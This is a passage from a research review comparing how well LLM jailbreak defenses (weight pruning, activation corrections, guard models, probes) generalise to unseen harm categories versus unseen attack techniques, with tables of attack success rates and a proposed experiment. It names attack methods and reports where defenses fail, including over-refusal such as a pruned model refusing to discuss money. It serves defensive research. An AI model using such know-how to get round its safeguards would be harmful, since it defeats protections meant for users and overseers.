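Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training is the reason harmful answers depend on so few weights. When they allowed a loss of up to five percentage points on trivia, pruning reduced harm by 92% in the finished version of Llama 3.1 8B and by 48% in the version that had only been pretrained.

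OLMo 3, an open model with checkpoints from each stage of its training, gives a more detailed picture. This table shows the largest reduction in harm for a loss of up to ten points on trivia, with refusals disabled and the start of the answer supplied:

| Model | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no explicit safety training | 40% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after imitating example answers | 39% |
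| OLMo 3 7B, after learning to prefer some answers over others | 94% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finished model | 97% |

The jump came with preference training, when OLMo learned to favor safe answers over unsafe ones. Before that, pruning mostly strengthened the model's refusals, and the benefit largely disappeared once the researchers disabled the refusals. The comparison doesn't prove that learning about safety caused the change, because each later checkpoint also had more training of other kinds. Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment is still needed.

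Protection may carry over between goals partly because safety training has already grouped those goals together. If so, the carryover is encouraging for a developer who wants to strengthen existing safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence that protection would extend to a harm that safety training left out.

### A correction learned from one kind of harm

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, ran a similar test on models that take images as well as text. Adding a picture to a harmful request can make such a model answer it, even though the text is still plainly harmful. The researchers calculated a "jailbreak direction" d by subtracting the average activation for 50 refused requests from the average for 50 that had succeeded. The amount by which an image moves a request along this direction is

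s = (h_image − h_text) · d

Here h_image is the activation for the request with the image, h_text is the activation for the text alone, and d has length 1. If the image's effect is closely enough aligned with d, the defense subtracts s · d from the activation. Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction in much the same way, but this correction removes only what the image added along d and keeps the rest of the image's effect.

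They calculated a separate direction for each of five categories of harm and tested it on the other four. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5, with the third column averaged over the four directions that came from other categories:

| Category tested | No defense | Direction from another category | Direction from the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal harm | 77% | 5% | 4% |
| Financial harm | 91% | 23% | 23% |
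| Privacy violations | 85% | 13% | 11% |
| Self-harm | 80% | 9% | 9% |
| Violence | 92% | 14% | 14% |

It made almost no difference which category the direction came from. Financial harm was the hardest to protect against, but the direction from the full dataset did no better on it.

The method accounts for some of this success. Like the shifts that Ball and colleagues calculated, s compares two versions of the same request, so most of the information about the goal cancels out. The direction d compares harmful requests with other harmful requests from the same category, so it probably contains little information about the category either. All the attacks also used the same technique, a related picture with the harmful keyword written on it. The result is strong evidence that this technique affects the model in the same way whatever the goal, but it doesn't show whether a defense that has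 to recognize harm would carry over to new goals.

### Guard models and unfamiliar categories

A guard model does have to recognize harm. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small guard that labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words behind its decision. When they removed four risk topics from the training data, the guard still did well on three of them, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%. A request to reproduce a novel uses very different words from a request for a weapon, which may be why training on the other topics didn't prepare the guard for it.

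Another approach is to tell the guard what to look for. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard with 3 billion parameters that receives a text and a question about it, such as whether it promotes violence. A developer can therefore add a new category by writing a new question. To test this, the researchers designed 52 narrow categories, separate from the 73 they had used to generate training data. The test pairs each text with a question about either its own category or a neighboring one. For example, if a text is about kidnapping and the question is about physical violence, the right answer is no, even though the text is harmful.

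The results below come from a validation set. The paper doesn't report the share of wrong matches, but it can be calculated from other figures in the paper. An untrained version of the model always answered no and was right 37.8% of the time, so that must be the share of texts that didn't match their question. Combining that share with the reported precision gives the share of wrong matches.

| Training data | Matching texts caught | Wrong matches (estimated) | F1 |
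|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety datasets | 46% | 8% | 61.1% |
| Public datasets and generated examples | 95% | 50% | 84.4% |
| Average of both models and a general-purpose one | 86% | 12% | 88.7% |

With public data alone, the guard missed more than half of the texts it should have caught. Adding generated examples raised F1 by 23 points, but much of that gain came from answering yes more often, including on half of the questions where the correct answer was no. The averaged model is a more convincing improvement because it caught nearly twice as many texts as the first model, with only slightly more wrong matches.

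The final guard scored 91.3% on a separate test set. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a larger OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before answering, scored 94.1%. *Shieldstral* attributes the larger model's result partly to its reasoning, which breaks an unfamiliar policy into familiar parts. That would be a sensible way to handle new goals.

However, the test mostly uses new definitions for harms similar to those in training. Ten of its twelve broad classes have a loose counterpart in the training list. For instance, "WMDs" in the test corresponds to "indiscriminate weapons" in training.

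A newer guard had less success with written policies. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies from one benchmark's training set raised the guard's score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, but barely helped on two others. Those benchmarks also differ in format, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the change of goal.

Probes look much better on this kind of test, though the results may be misleading. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a test that left out each of 14 harm categories in turn from BeaverTails, a public dataset. A probe transferred from one model to another still ranked harmful examples above harmless ones essentially every time in every category, but the paper warns that the two groups are very easy to tell apart in this dataset. On harder material, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite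 Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe can therefore pass a test on a held-out category by detecting alarming language that all the categories share.

### Are goals easier than techniques?

Protection seems to carry over better to new goals than to new techniques. A correction derived from one category of harm worked almost perfectly on four others, and pruning based on one category reduced harm in nearly all the rest. By comparison, Kirch and colleagues' probes often performed close to chance on a new technique, and Peng and colleagues' rapid-response guard was tested only on variants of techniques from its training.

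But the two studies with the best results on new goals also tested new techniques, and they did well on many of those too. Orgad and colleagues chose weights from answers to plain requests, with no jailbreak prompts involved. They then attacked the pruned models in several ways:

| Attack | Model | Harm score before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending found by automated search | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.002 |
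| Persona prompt with translated request | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Base64 | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 256 examples of a compliant model | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 256 examples of a compliant model | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Llama's result in the last row is the clear exception. With 16 examples instead of 256, its harm score was slightly higher after pruning than before. A technique can therefore get around this defense in one model and fail in another. The vision-language correction also reduced the success rates of five other image-based attacks from 64–85% to 9–15%, about as well as it did on new categories. It offers no protection against jailbreaks that use only text.

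*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes another defense that transferred well between techniques. The defense adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average after training on plain harmful requests only, and 96.6% when the training also included handwritten jailbreaks and prompt endings found by search. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. Poor transfer between techniques is evidently avoidable, although a single technique could still work despite a high average.

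The apparent advantage for goals could also come from the choice of defense. Pruning and subtracting a shift both change how a model behaves, and this can work against a new technique even when probes like those of Kirch and colleagues fail on it. Comparing a pruning result for goals with a probe result for techniques therefore confounds the type of defense with the difference between goals and techniques.

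Transfer between goals may be harder than results on AdvBench suggest, because AdvBench prompts are mostly short instructions to write or make something harmful, whatever the category. A defense can learn that form from requests for malware and recognize it in requests for hate speech. Islam and Surdeanu's guard failed on copyright violations, which don't take this form.

Goals, like techniques, have no common scale of newness. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a jailbreak classifier with one technique held out at a time. Detection was nearly perfect for three techniques that claim special privileges, because similar ones remained in the training data. It fell furthest for ethical appeals, the technique least like the others. Among goals, privacy violations may be similarly close to malware, while copyright violations are probably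 further from it. A defense's average performance on "new goals" or "new techniques" therefore depends on how many of them closely resemble those in its training data.

These tests also mostly leave out the hardest goals. They cover familiar categories like violence, self-harm and malware, and most of the requests are plainly harmful. A specialist question about chemistry, by contrast, may contain no alarming words, and even people disagree about how to answer dual-use requests. A defense that carries over from malware to hate speech might still miss such questions, or block chemists who ask them for good reasons.

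The evidence suggests that protection often carries over between familiar kinds of plainly harmful request, and does so more consistently than between techniques. But nobody has shown that the same defense handles new goals better than new techniques when both are equally far from what it was trained on.

### Holding out both at once

Settling the question would require testing one defense on new goals, new techniques, and both together. Existing attack collections don't always allow this. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that all the prompts for one attack in a public collection shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in their endings, so a detector could do well on them by recognizing the request. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests and also tested each request without the ending, which separates the effect of the technique from that of the goal.

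A suitable grid of prompts already exists. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, combined 1,120 harmful requests from 24 categories with 22 attacks. Including the plain requests, this gives 25,760 prompts. The experiment could use them as follows:

1. Sort the categories into six groups and the attacks into five families, keeping close relatives together.
2. Train the defense once on all groups and families, six times without one group of goals, five times without one family of techniques, and 30 times without one of each. Use the same number of harmful examples and the same harmless data every time.
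3. Adjust each of the 42 versions to flag the same share of harmless prompts.
4. Test them on requests that none of the versions saw in training.

Every test prompt would then have four results. For a role-play about fraud, say, they would come from versions trained with both fraud and role-play, without fraud, without role-play, and without either. If p is the probability that the defense stops the attack, the results would fit

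log[p / (1 − p)] = μ − aT − bG − cTG

T is 1 if training left out the technique, G is 1 if training left out the goal, and each is 0 otherwise. Protection carries over better to new goals than to new techniques if b is smaller than a. The last term, c, measures any extra loss when both are new.

As an invented example, suppose the defense stops 95% of attacks when it has trained on both the technique and the goal, 90% when it has trained on only the technique, and 70% when it has trained on only the goal. The odds of stopping an attack are then 19, 9 and 2.33. If c is zero, the odds when it has trained on neither are 9 × 2.33 / 19, or about 1.1, so it should stop about 52% of attacks. A much lower rate would mean the defense had relied on recognizing at least one of the two.

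Comparing versions of the defense on the same prompts also accounts for techniques that are hard to defend against even after training on them. If the defense stops 40% of PAIR prompts with training on them and 38% without it, the low rate is due to PAIR's strength rather than its absence from training.

Matching false-alarm rates matters because small changes in training can shift how readily a defense flags anything. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the only harmless prompts used to train one guard were safe requests containing alarming words. The guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts scores close to the maximum. Keeping false alarms down required a threshold so high that the guard caught only 40% of harmful prompts, and 18% on outside data. Adding ordinary harmless prompts to the training data fixed most of the problem.

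*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also reports that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, so a single threshold isn't enough. Researchers should therefore report false alarms separately for harmless prompts that use the held-out technique and for legitimate questions about the held-out topic. Otherwise a defense could appear to protect against financial crime by refusing to discuss money, much as the pruned Llama model did.

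Leaving fraud out of the defense's training data doesn't make it a new goal if the developer has already trained the underlying model to refuse fraud. Researchers could avoid this by starting from an early OLMo checkpoint and controlling all the refusal training themselves. They should also make one of the held-out groups a specialist subject such as chemistry, with experts deciding which questions the model should answer.
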